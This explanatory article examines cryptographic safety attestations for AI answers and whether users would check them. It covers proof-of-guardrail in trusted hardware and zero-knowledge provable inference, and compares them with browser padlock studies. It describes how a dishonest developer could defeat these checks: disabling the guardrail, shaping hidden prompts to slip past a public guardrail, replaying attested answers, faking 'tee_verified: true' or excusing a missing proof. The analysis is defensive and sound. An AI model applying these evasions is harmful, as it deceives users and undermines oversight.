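# Will ordinary users check AI safety attestations or ignore them?

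## What a safety proof for an AI answer shows and how it is checked

A safety attestation is a signed statement about a safety measure in an AI system that outsiders can test. The measure may be a guardrail, which is a program that screens the system's inputs, actions or answers for unsafe content, or a set of tests that the model passed before release. AI companies have long published claims about their safety measures on their websites, but readers have had no way to test them. Researchers have now built systems that attach such a statement to a single answer, with a cryptographic proof that an outsider can check without access to the company's machines. It is not yet clear whether ordinary users will check these proofs or ignore them. A proof deters a dishonest developer only if somebody is likely to check it, so if ordinary users do not, someone else has to.

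*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Sahara AI's web page for the project, which has the same title, illustrates the problem with an invented chatbot, ALICE Finance Copilot. A user asks it whether to invest in ALICE stock. The chat window carries labels such as "Fact-checked responses", and the chatbot answers that analysts project a tenfold return within 12 months. The company has switched off the fact checker and told the model to promote the stock even if it must exaggerate, but nothing on the screen shows this. In a second version, the fact checker runs inside protected hardware, the chatbot recommends talking to a licensed adviser, and a small line under the answer reads "Guardrail attested · click to verify".

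Suppose the user clicks. What the click can establish depends on a few pieces of cryptography, all of them older than modern chatbots.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function turns a text or program of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. The same input always gives the same string. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input that produces the same string as a given one. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same program by comparing the short strings instead of the programs themselves.

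A digital signature shows that a statement was signed with a particular private key and has not changed since. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. The signature does not show who owns the key, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a given party. The party that signs the certificate may need a certificate of its own, so certificates form a chain that ends at a root key the checker has already decided to trust.

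A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that runs code in isolation, so that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter it. Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". When a program loads into a TEE, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The TEE can then sign a statement containing the measurement. The operator cannot access the signing key, and the key's certificate chain leads back to the chip maker or the cloud provider. Engineers call this remote attestation. Someone far away who cannot inspect the machine compares the measurement in the statement with a reference value, which is the measurement that the published code should produce.

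*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an AI system's own signed records to an aircraft crew's logbook, which is only as reliable as the crew. A hardware attestation is closer to a flight recorder, because a party other than the operator built and sealed it. One still has to trust the manufacturer, so hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", as Sokolov puts it.

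### Who checks and who acts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for these arrangements, set out in 2023 in *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. People often call *RFC 9334* the standard for remote attestation, but its formal status is informational. It supplies an architecture and a set of terms, and leaves the data formats to other documents.

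The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, such as a signed measurement. The verifier is the person or program that checks this evidence against reference values and endorsements. Endorsements are a manufacturer's signed assurances that its hardware measures and signs correctly. The relying party is the person or program that acts on the verifier's result, such as a bank's server that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state.

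In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result, and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its own choosing. In both models, the relying party must trust the verifier. One person or program can also hold several roles at once. An ALICE user who tests the raw proof personally is both verifier and relying party, which removes one party to trust but adds a good deal of work.

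Birkholz and colleagues list seven use cases, among them network access, medical data, power grids and biometric login. In all of them the relying party is a router, a server, a website or a watchdog timer, which runs the same comparison every time under a fixed policy, rather than a person reading a screen. In a later draft from the same series, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, Birkholz, Fossati and others wrote in 2026 that it is "unrealistic that every Relying Party is capable of the appraisal of Evidence", and they therefore assign that work to a dedicated verifier. They were writing about computers, but proof-of-guardrail, at least in its demonstration, gives the same job to a person with a question about their savings.

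### Proof-of-guardrail, step by step

Jin and colleagues are concerned with developers who advertise a guardrail and then skip it, weaken it or set it up wrongly. Developers will not publish everything to show that they used the guardrail properly, because their prompts and agent designs are trade secrets. The system therefore splits the software in two. A public wrapper program, f, contains the guardrail and its settings. The developer's private agent enters the wrapper afterwards as a secret input, s. If the user's message is x and the response is r, the whole computation is r = f(x, s), where outsiders know f, x and r but never learn s.

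The hardware measures the wrapper when it loads, producing the measurement m. The private agent loads only afterward, so m does not depend on it. The wrapper then sits between the agent and everything else. In Jin and colleagues' version, the agent can reach a language model only through a relay program inside the TEE, and the relay applies the guardrail to the inputs, tool calls and outputs that pass through it.

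When a response is ready, the wrapper computes a commitment d = Hash(x, r), a fingerprint of the message and response together. It passes d to the TEE, which puts d and m into one document and signs it. The user receives the response and the signed document, and whoever acts as verifier runs three tests:

1. Does the signature hold, and does its certificate chain lead back to the TEE platform's root key?
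2. Does the measurement m equal the reference value for the published wrapper code?
3. Does the hash of the message sent and the text received equal d?

A valid signature means that a real TEE produced the document and that nobody has edited it. A matching m means that the program inside the TEE was the published wrapper. Anyone can read that wrapper's code and see that it computes d from the text that went through the guardrail, so a matching d means that the user's screen shows that same text. The argument fails if any one test is missing. Without the comparison of measurements, for instance, a developer could run a wrapper with an empty guardrail in a real TEE and still obtain a valid signature.

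Jin and colleagues simulated one kind of cheating against each test. Changing a line of code in the guardrail produced a mismatched measurement in 10 of 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed document produced an invalid signature in 100 of 100, and changing the response after signing produced a mismatched hash in 100 of 100. The mathematics predicts perfect scores, so these trials are better read as a check that the software works than as evidence about how clever attackers would fare.

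Jin and colleagues measured performance on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can use tools and answer messages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They tested two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact checker that extracts the claims from an answer and searches the web for each. They report an average added delay of 34%, but their four separate results range from 25% to 38%, with a plain mean nearer 30%. Llama Guard's check rose from about 0.42 to 0.55 seconds, and Loki's from 16 to 20 seconds. Making the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5.

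Money is a somewhat larger obstacle than time. The enclave has to hold a whole operating system kernel in memory, which requires a machine that costs $0.192 an hour. An ordinary deployment could run on one that costs $0.0104, about 18 times less. Both sums are trivial for a service with paying customers, but they may not be for a hobbyist's free bot. Jin and colleagues expect developers to pay when users have little trust in them, because the proof could win those users over. This assumes that users respond to the proof, which the experiments did not test because they had no human participants.

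### Checking one by hand

Sahara AI lists the steps a user would carry out. The user first sends the chatbot a command to obtain the full attestation document, which in the paper's example is a block of 6,484 characters with no readable words. The user decodes this block and runs a script to test the signature chain. The user then compares the measurement, a string of 96 letters and digits, with an expected string that the developer has published or that the user has computed by building the wrapper from its source code. Finally, the user hashes the response text and compares that hash as well.

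Each comparison is simple, but the project's own examples show how easily one could go wrong. The measurement in the paper's sample conversation begins with 5760ec, while the expected value on the project's web page begins with 998908. The two presumably come from different builds of the code, since any update to the wrapper changes its measurement. But a careful user who compared the sample proof with the web page would see a failed check and could not tell whether the cause was an update or fraud.

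In the sample conversation, the reply on the screen differs from the text that was attested. A user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token and adds "Attest your answer". The reply on the screen opens by telling the user not to put "the entire $20,000" into the token, while the text in the attestation document opens with "Do not put the whole". The wording probably changed because the agent in the demonstration drafts a response, submits the draft for attestation, and then writes its message to the user. The advice is the same, so the difference does no harm here. But the web page's instructions have the user hash the copy of the response inside the document, and that copy will match its own fingerprint whatever the screen shows. A user who followed the instructions would get a pass without having checked the words they read. They would also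 need to compare the two texts, by eye or with software.

The same message includes the line "tee_verified: true". The chatbot being checked wrote that line, and a chatbot with no guardrail or TEE could write it too.

The chat demonstration also differs from the design in what it hashes. In the design, d covers both the message and the response, but the chat version hashes only the response. A developer could then, in principle, obtain an attested answer to a harmless question and serve it in reply to a different one. An answer such as "No, that carries little risk" could be right for the first question and badly wrong for the second. Engineers usually prevent this kind of reuse by requiring proof that an attestation is fresh, for example by having the verifier supply a random number that the attester must include. Sokolov tested this on an emulated security chip, and the check correctly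 failed when he replayed an old attestation against a new random number. The documents in the chat demonstration carry a timestamp, which helps if somebody checks it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the proof passes all three tests, run correctly by the user or by a program acting for the user, then the user knows that a particular guardrail processed the answer. The answer may still be unsafe or false, and Jin and colleagues write that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

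The simplest reason is that guardrails make mistakes. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages to chatbots, Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of what it flagged was actually unsafe (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two rates and has a maximum of 1, was 0.56. Each unsafe item it missed could have carried a valid attestation. Loki did better in the fact-checking test, catching 81% of false items, but it recognised only 61% of the true ones as true. If the ALICE chatbot's claims were typical of that test, roughly one false claim in five would reach the user with a valid proof attached. These scores cover only two tools on two datasets, and a better guardrail would make fewer mistakes. However, an attestation would not show how often a guardrail fails, because the measurement only identifies the program.

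A dishonest developer can also work around the guardrail. The verifier needs the guardrail's code to know which measurement to expect, so the code must be public. The developer can therefore study it and shape the hidden agent's prompts until misleading answers get past the guardrail. In this form of jailbreaking, the developer tricks the guardrail and the user is the victim, whereas the term usually refers to a user tricking a model. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers in this way while presenting valid proofs. It is hard to see a full remedy within the scheme, since checking the proof requires public code, which also helps the developer evade the guardrail.

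The wrapper might also contain a flaw. If the private agent can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, it may be able to switch off the guardrail after the hardware takes the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, with no executable code.

An attestation covers only the code that runs inside the protected area. In these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers, and the wrapper called them over the internet. The attestation therefore covers the code that sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but not the service itself. The wrapper can include checks that it reaches the right server, but the verifier still has to decide whether to trust what that server returns. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with a weather report. Trusted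 hardware can guarantee that a program fetched the report from a named website, but not that the report is correct. Loki checks claims by searching the web, so the verifier has to trust both the search and the pages it finds.

These limits mean the proof shows less than the badge suggests, but it is still useful. In the first ALICE scenario, the company turned off the fact checker without effort or risk of discovery. If somebody checks the proof, the company would have to write prompts that defeat the fact checker and keep them working, which takes skill and effort. Negligent developers, who are probably more common than malicious ones, would find out that their guardrail was not running. Someone must still judge whether the guardrail is a good choice. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on a community's view of best practice for this, so auditors and researchers would do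 part of the judging before any user sees an answer.

### Proofs about the model itself

Some other proofs cover the model itself rather than a filter around it. In attestable audits, a 2025 proposal that Jin and colleagues name as the most closely related to their own, a TEE certifies that the model a user is talking to has passed certain safety tests. The certificate applies to the model as a whole, so it does not show how the model behaved on a particular answer. It also requires a new audit when the model changes, whereas a developer using proof-of-guardrail can change the private agent and keep the same wrapper.

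Another kind of proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, here the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint, and then proves that those weights produced the output. The verifier does not have to trust a chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to TEE attestation because it depends on the vendor's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical side effects.

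Until recently, proofs took too much computation to be practical, and they still take far more than running the model. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as running the model normally and produces a proof of nearly 19 megabytes for each 1,024-token request.

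*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a second system from the same month. Proving an answer with it takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Solberg also points out that a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the point at which it stopped, a difference that a user could easily miss. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak a private model's weights, so he offers them for open models and for auditors who can handle files of 100 megabytes or more.

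| | Proof-of-guardrail | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a valid proof establishes | A known guardrail processed this response | A committed model produced the checked output | A committed model produced the whole reply |
| Must the checker trust hardware? | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of making it | 25–38% more delay, plus about 0.1 seconds | 72–94 times normal GPU cost | 41–50 times normal computing time |
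| Size of the proof | About 6,500 characters | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Time to check it | About 5 milliseconds | 17–21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |

Some methods reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that examines only the activations along a path through the network, and reports a checking time of 12 milliseconds, against 2.36 seconds for an older zero-knowledge system. Song has the provider prove a random sample of the computation. This gives less certainty, because under his default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. He argues that the kinds of cheating providers have reason to attempt, such as substituting a cheaper model, would corrupt far more than half of the computation.

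Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the workload. FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for an integer version of the model instead. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of one model picked the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer version.

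None of this settles the ALICE user's question about the stock. The zero-knowledge systems show whether the response came from the model the developer named or from a substitute, which is the question posed in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The named model would pass this check even if its system prompt told it to deceive the user. In principle, a provider could use the same method to prove that a guardrail model ran, without needing trusted hardware. But the proof still wouldn't show that the answer is safe, and checking it would take 17 seconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for the trusted-hardware check.

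### From a valid proof to a decision

For a proof to change what a person does, the person has to notice it, know what it means, run the check, interpret the result, and act on it, in that order. The computing in the third step takes 5 milliseconds and is the easiest part of the process.

Whether users notice the proof depends on where it appears. On the ALICE page, it is one line of small type beneath the answer, and someone who has just asked about an investment may miss it while reading the answer. The chat demonstration relies on users to ask for an attestation, which people who have never heard of attestations will not do, but the agent can also offer one when the question seems important.

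Users can easily misunderstand a safety proof, because the natural reading is that the AI's advice is sound, and that reading is wrong. "Guardrail attested" appears in the same window as "Safety-first AI" and "Fact-checked responses", and a reasonable person could take all three for the same kind of reassurance. Ignoring the badge leaves a user no worse off, but someone who misreads it may rely on the advice more than they would have without any proof.

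To run the check, a person needs a verifier that does not belong to the developer and a reference value from a source they have reason to trust. Clicking the badge may supply neither. If the click opens a green tick on the developer's own page, the developer has checked its own system. Sokolov sees the separation of the verifier from the system under test as the whole point of the architecture, and a badge in the developer's chat window can remove that separation without any visible sign. To keep the two separate, the person can run the scripts themselves or let a browser or another independent program do it.

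The reader must then interpret the result. A pass has the limited meaning set out above, while a failure could mean fraud, a software update, or a stray space in the copied text. Sokolov proposes a small vocabulary for non-specialist reviewers, in which "Attested" means that the evidence matched the reference value, "Contested" that it contradicted it, and "Expired" that the evidence was out of date. These words are a clear improvement on a string of 96 characters, but he has not tested them on readers. Many people might think "Contested" less serious than it is, since it can mean that the model was swapped or a filter disabled.

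Last, the person has to act on the result by holding off on the purchase, asking elsewhere, or no longer using the service. Someone who already wanted to buy the token and does not understand why the check failed can buy it anyway.

If 80% of the people who reached each of the five steps completed it, about 33% would finish all five. If only 50% completed each step, about 3% would finish. These percentages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI attestations.

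## Whether people notice and understand the browser padlock

Researchers have measured several of these steps for an older proof, the one behind the padlock in a web browser's address bar. Like an AI attestation, that proof depends on a chain of signed certificates. The padlock is a passive indicator, meaning people can ignore it without interrupting their task, just as they can ignore a line of small type under a chatbot's answer. Browsers have shown the padlock since the 1990s, so ordinary people have had longer to get used to it than to any other sign backed by cryptography.

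The padlock is also easier to use than the AI proofs, because the browser runs the cryptographic check automatically on every page. The user only has to look at the icon, understand it, and notice when it is missing. Studies of the padlock seem to contradict one another unless we consider these abilities separately. People look at the padlock, at least when they are thinking about security, and most connect it with security in some way, but far fewer notice when it is missing.

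### What the padlock certified

When a browser fetches a page over HTTP, anyone on the network between the user and the website, such as whoever runs a café's wifi, can read or change it. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and requires the website to present a certificate for the domain name in the address bar. The certificate must be signed by a certificate authority, a company whose root key the browser trusts. Ordinary certificates are cheap and easy to get, because the website's owner only has to prove control of the domain.

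A padlock beside examplebank.com therefore meant that the browser had a private connection to whoever controlled examplebank.com, and that nobody had altered the page on the way. The domain's owner might be a bank or a thief. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) also notes that HTTPS guarantees only the connection, and that the website itself could be malicious or compromised.

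Some companies paid more for an extended validation (EV) certificate. Before issuing one, the certificate authority spends days or weeks confirming the legal entity behind the site. Most major browsers used to display that entity's name and country next to the address. The idea was that customers would notice the name was missing from a fake site and leave.

### Who looks at the lock

In *Gathering evidence*, a preliminary study, Whalen and Inkpen (2005) used an eye tracker to record which parts of the browser people looked at. Participants commonly looked at the lock, but they almost entirely ignored the option to click on it and rarely used the certificate information. After signing in to a site, they stopped looking for security information.

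Felt and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people look at indicators. But *Real world decision making logging into secure vs insecure websites* (2017) reports that the participants showed no security-directed behaviour until the researchers primed them to think about security. Both accounts can be right, since a person who is already wondering whether a site is secure knows where to look. Someone who asks a chatbot about their savings, however, is probably not thinking about security.

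Asking people to look for fake sites does not always make them check the connection indicators. In a 2006 experiment described by Felt and colleagues, researchers asked 22 people to identify phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, and 17 never checked the indicators. Whalen and Inkpen found that people paid attention to the padlock only around the time they signed in. This is also a problem for per-response proofs, which are each tied to one AI answer, because users would have to keep checking them throughout the conversation.

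### What people took it to mean

Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote a Chrome extension to ask volunteers, when they opened a suitable page, what the symbol beside the address meant. They collected 1,329 answers in 2015. Of the 733 people who saw the green lock, 40% mentioned the connection, 34% named HTTPS or a related protocol, and 36% wrote something more general about security (some answers fell into several groups). Only about 3% wrongly took the lock as a sign that the website was trustworthy.

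The other 596 people saw the white page symbol that Chrome then used for unencrypted HTTP. Only 21% wrote that the page or connection was not secure. About 24% described the menu that clicking the symbol opens, 9% mistakenly connected the symbol with the website's logo, and 8% called the page regular or normal. The volunteers understood the sign for a secure connection much better than the sign for an insecure one. They were also unusually technical, since many came from technology news sites and 90% were men, so the general public probably understood less.

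Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. They report that 89% had misconceptions about the padlock. This figure differs so much from the 3% above largely because of how they asked and counted. Respondents could tick several meanings from a list, and 70% ticked the correct one, that the connection is secure. But 74% ticked "the website is secure" and 51% ticked "it is safe to enter data on this web site". Only 11% ticked the correct meaning and nothing else.

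The 89% is made up of 59% who knew the right meaning but added others and 30% who missed it entirely. This is a strict count, because it treats the belief that one can safely enter data as wrong when it is partly true, since nobody on the network can read the data on the way. The 30% is a better estimate of how many people had the wrong idea altogether. But the extra meanings are what matter when someone is deciding whether to trust a website, and most people had added at least one.

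Felt and colleagues tested 40 icons, eight shapes in five colours, and found no clear winner. They kept the green lock largely because people already knew it. They then paired each of three icons with seven phrases and showed the combinations to 6,462 people, about 300 per combination. With the green lock and the word "Secure", 41% said they would browse normally and 17% said they would leave. With the more exact "Encrypted", the figures were 33% and 28%. Felt and colleagues chose "Secure", partly because it is less technical.

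Felt and colleagues measured users' sense of safety, so their test favoured the reassuring word "Secure" over the exact one. Only 15% of the people who saw "Secure" thought the site might try to put a virus or other malware on their computer, although an encrypted connection does not stop a malicious site from doing so. The researchers concluded that people read the lock as a sign of security in general. A designer of AI badges must also choose between reassuring and exact wording. "Guardrail attested" is accurate, but it may put people off or mean nothing to them, while "Safety checked" would reassure them about things nobody has checked.

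### Who notices a missing sign

For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University, nearly all of them students, and gave them a series of small online banking tasks. Some played the role of a doctor with a test account. Others used their own accounts. During one task, a program on the laptop removed the lock icon and the letters "https" from the page where customers enter their passwords. (The real connection to the bank remained secure, but the participants could not see that.)

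Schechter and colleagues could confirm what 63 participants did, and all 63 entered their passwords. They included 27 people using their own accounts and 18 whose instructions stressed that the person they were playing worried about password security. Nobody mentioned the missing signs when asked on the task sheet about difficulties. Zero out of 27 is statistically compatible with up to about 10% of customers reacting to the missing signs, but it is still a very poor result for signs meant to protect bank accounts.

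The bank had a second sign, a picture that each customer chose and that appeared above the password box on the genuine site. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in if the picture was missing. In a later task, Schechter and colleagues replaced it with a notice that the feature was being upgraded, with "maintenance" misspelled. Of 25 people using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway. An attacker can therefore remove a sign and give an excuse for its absence. A dishonest AI developer could easily do the same by writing "Attestation temporarily unavailable" under an answer.

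In the final task, a full-page warning stopped 14 of the 22 people who were using their own accounts and whose behaviour the researchers could confirm. They had already encountered two other clues by then, so this is not a fair comparison between a warning and a missing lock.

The experiment is old. Participants used Internet Explorer 6, which put the lock in the bottom right corner of the window, whereas later browsers moved it next to the address. The bank's pictures may also have drawn attention away from the lock. Three people refused to take part because they were worried about their banking data, so the sample may have lost a few of its most careful members. Without these problems the count might not have been zero, but it seems unlikely that it would have been large.

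More people noticed the padlock in the 2022 survey. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed each respondent a picture of an unfamiliar online plant shop and asked how trustworthy it seemed and why. The address bar had the usual padlock, a neutral settings icon in its place, or no icon.

| Icon beside the address | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would probably order (everyone) | Would probably order (those who mentioned it) | Would probably order (the rest) |
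|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Neutral icon | 23% | 53% | 21% | about 63% |
| No icon | 26% | 50% | 17% | 61% |

The "about 63%" is not in their paper but is calculated from the other figures in its row. The last column hardly changes, so people who did not mention the padlock were about as willing to order without it as with it. Removing the padlock cut orders from 74% to 50%, and nearly all of that drop came from the minority who commented on it. They may have been more cautious shoppers to begin with, but we would expect this pattern if a passive sign protects only the people who watch for it.

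About a quarter of these respondents noticed a missing padlock, whereas none of Schechter's participants acted on one. This is probably because the survey asked people to judge a shop's trustworthiness, while the bank customers had a task to finish. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people in real browsing think less about the lock and may not make conscious decisions about trust at all. Their 23% and 26% are therefore better treated as upper limits on how many people would notice a missing padlock in real browsing.

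### Removing the company names

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, avoided this problem by observing real browsing. In January 2019 they hid the EV company names from 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw the names. Each group contained millions of installations, and the padlock stayed in place for both.

Hiding the names did not make people more hesitant, which suggests that they had not relied on them. The rate of form submissions per visit to an EV page was 43.45% with the names and 43.49% without. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, people accepted 55.5% of the time with the names and 55.9% without. Time on the page, downloads and departures did not differ significantly either. Among the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates, one had fewer visits without the names, 14.3 per user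 instead of 18.6, and the difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Thompson and colleagues could not measure some responses, such as typing in a throwaway password, and they did not test a site with an obviously wrong address. But the experiment resembles the attack that the names were supposed to expose, in which a fake site is perfect except for its certificate.

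In a follow-up survey, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some versions had a false country code, such as Russia's or Brazil's, beside the company name. No more than 8% in any group remarked on anything odd, and people felt as comfortable logging in as they did with the right code. The false codes simulated a real weakness in EV certificates. One researcher had obtained a genuine certificate for "Stripe, Inc.", a company he had registered in a different state from the payments firm of that name.

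Companies paid extra for EV certificates, but displaying the company name in the browser did not change form submissions or card use. The busiest EV sites were familiar names, and such a sign may matter more when users don't know the service. Jin and colleagues expect that a proof could win over distrustful users, but the evidence on padlocks and company names gives little reason to assume that users will favor a service because its proof is stronger.

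The same experiment provides the best available field data on how often people click on such a sign. When the browser showed the company name, people opened the panel behind it on 0.25% of page loads, or one in 400. When it showed only a padlock, they did so on 0.02%, or one in 5,000. In both groups, people opened the certificate itself about twice in every 100,000 page loads. Some of the extra clicks on company names may have been accidental, since the name made a larger target. By contrast, when von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, half clicked on the padlock.

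Browser users lose little by not clicking the padlock, because the browser has already run the check. With an AI badge that reads "click to verify", the check doesn't run until the user clicks. If people clicked on these badges as rarely as they clicked on padlocks, a dishonest developer could send out thousands of answers before any user checked one. Such rare checks could still catch persistent cheating, depending on what the user who discovers it does next, but they would offer almost no protection to the person reading a particular answer.

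### How a true sign misled people

For some years, treating the padlock as a sign that a site was honest did little harm. Felt and colleagues explain that certificates were once too difficult for a typical phishing site to get, so the padlock tended to appear on legitimate sites. Then certificates became cheap and easy to obtain, and phishing sites began using them too. In 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon. By early 2021, 82.7% of phishing attacks used certificates, according to a figure from the security company PhishLabs quoted by von Zezschwitz and colleagues.

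The padlock on a phishing page correctly showed that the victim had a private connection to the domain in the address bar, but that domain belonged to a thief. Better cryptography could not have helped, because the cryptography had worked as intended.

Noticing the padlock could make people less safe if they misunderstand it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues summarise a 2019 experiment by Ma and others in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed HTTPS signs. In their own survey, among respondents who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the plant shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Getting users to pay more attention to a safety sign helps only if they also know what the sign covers.

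Giving people more detail does not necessarily correct the error. In the last part of the survey, respondents saw Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure. Among those who had complained about the missing padlock in the version with no icon, the share who would probably order rose from 17% to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues see this as good news for browser designers, because the panel can reassure people once the icon is gone. But these people had learned nothing about whether the shop would send the plants. An AI attestation with a page of technical details might reassure people in the same way, whether or not they understood the details.

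What happened with the padlock could happen with a guardrail badge. At first, a developer who runs a guardrail in protected hardware is probably more careful than most, so users who read too much into the badge will often be right. But the hardware is cheap to rent, and a fraudulent financial chatbot that evades its own guardrail could soon carry the badge too. Reading "guardrail attested" as "safe" is still a smaller mistake than reading the padlock that way, provided the guardrail is effective. Passing a fact checker that catches most false claims is some evidence that an answer is true, while the padlock is no evidence that a page is honest.

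The AI badge is at a disadvantage to the padlock because a chatbot's developer usually controls the whole window, and there may be no equivalent of the browser's address bar. The browser draws the padlock in that bar, where a website cannot normally alter it. Even so, several people in the 2006 phishing experiment thought a lock mattered more inside the page, where any website can put a picture of one.

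### From marking the safe to marking the unsafe

Google gradually changed Chrome to mark insecure pages instead of secure ones, so that people no longer had to notice when a mark was missing. Felt and colleagues had tested labels for HTTP pages in their 2016 work. When the label beside a black circle was "http", 38% of respondents said they would leave and 21% said they would browse normally. When it was "Not secure", 58% said they would leave and 9% said they would browse normally. The earlier results suggest that far fewer people would act on these intentions.

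But much of the web still used HTTP then, and Felt and colleagues did not want to frighten people away from the internet. They planned to introduce "Not secure" gradually, starting with Chrome's private browsing mode. Chrome later put the label on HTTP pages generally. In 2018 Google announced that it would move towards removing the positive signs, so that "the default unmarked state is secure". In 2023 Chrome replaced the lock with a neutral settings icon like the one in the plant shop survey.

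The "Not secure" label is still a passive indicator, and people can overlook it as easily as a padlock. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) add in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the label never appears on many HTTP connections, because they last only a moment before the site redirects to HTTPS. When it does appear, the browser has already made the connection and exposed the user's data. Chrome's remedy was an interrupting warning, which stops the task until the user responds and had been available since 2022 to people who turned on a setting. In October 2025 Google announced that it would turn the setting on for everyone a year later, and on 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that it had done so. Chrome now asks for permission before it opens a public website without HTTPS.

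Google waited because the warnings would have appeared too often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for about 30–45% of Chrome's page loads in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020. In 2015, a warning before every HTTP page would have interrupted people on more than half of the pages they opened. Even with HTTPS at 95%, it would have been a regular nuisance, so Google limited it. Chrome does not warn about local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because their owners cannot easily get a certificate that browsers trust. It also does not repeat a warning for a site that the user visits regularly. With these limits, nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026).

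High coverage also makes a missing proof more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI answer in 1,000 comes from a service that has secretly switched off its safety filter and so cannot produce a valid proof. If only 2% of the other answers carry proofs, an answer without one has about a 1 in 980 chance of coming from the bad service, barely higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for any answer. If 98% of the others carry proofs, the chance is about 1 in 21. The same reasoning applies to any sign that honest parties can display and dishonest ones cannot. While the sign is rare, its absence is almost worthless as evidence, so it is fairly sensible for people to ignore that absence.

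Most AI answers carry no proof, so a "No proof" label would appear on nearly everything and people would soon see it as normal, much as some of Felt's volunteers saw the white symbol for HTTP. For now, AI services can only mark the answers that have a proof, an approach that worked badly for the padlock. The web took about five years to go from a minority of encrypted page loads to nearly all of them, and roughly six more to reach a default warning. AI proofs might spread faster, since proof-of-guardrail takes few resources. But while a browser can treat HTTPS as present or absent, AI proofs have no agreed minimum standard, so an answer might have a valid proof for a useless guardrail.

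However, a warning can make sense before coverage is universal. When Google excluded private addresses, the HTTPS share on Linux rose from 84% to nearly 97%, because most of the remaining HTTP traffic there was local. Similarly, an app store or a bank could require a proof on every answer from the financial chatbots it hosts. A missing proof would then be rare enough within that service to justify an interruption, even if most AI answers elsewhere had no proof. The warning would have to appear before the user acts on the answer. The store or bank would have to show it, because a developer who skips the guardrail has no reason to point out that the proof is missing.

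## How people respond to certificate warnings

A warning that interrupts the user fixes the padlock's main weakness, because nobody can reach the page without noticing the warning. Researchers have disagreed about how many people then heed it. In laboratory studies, most participants clicked straight past browser certificate warnings. When researchers later counted what people did on their own computers, the results depended heavily on the browser. A failed AI proof would probably produce a similar warning, so it matters which results to believe and why they differ.

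### What triggers a warning

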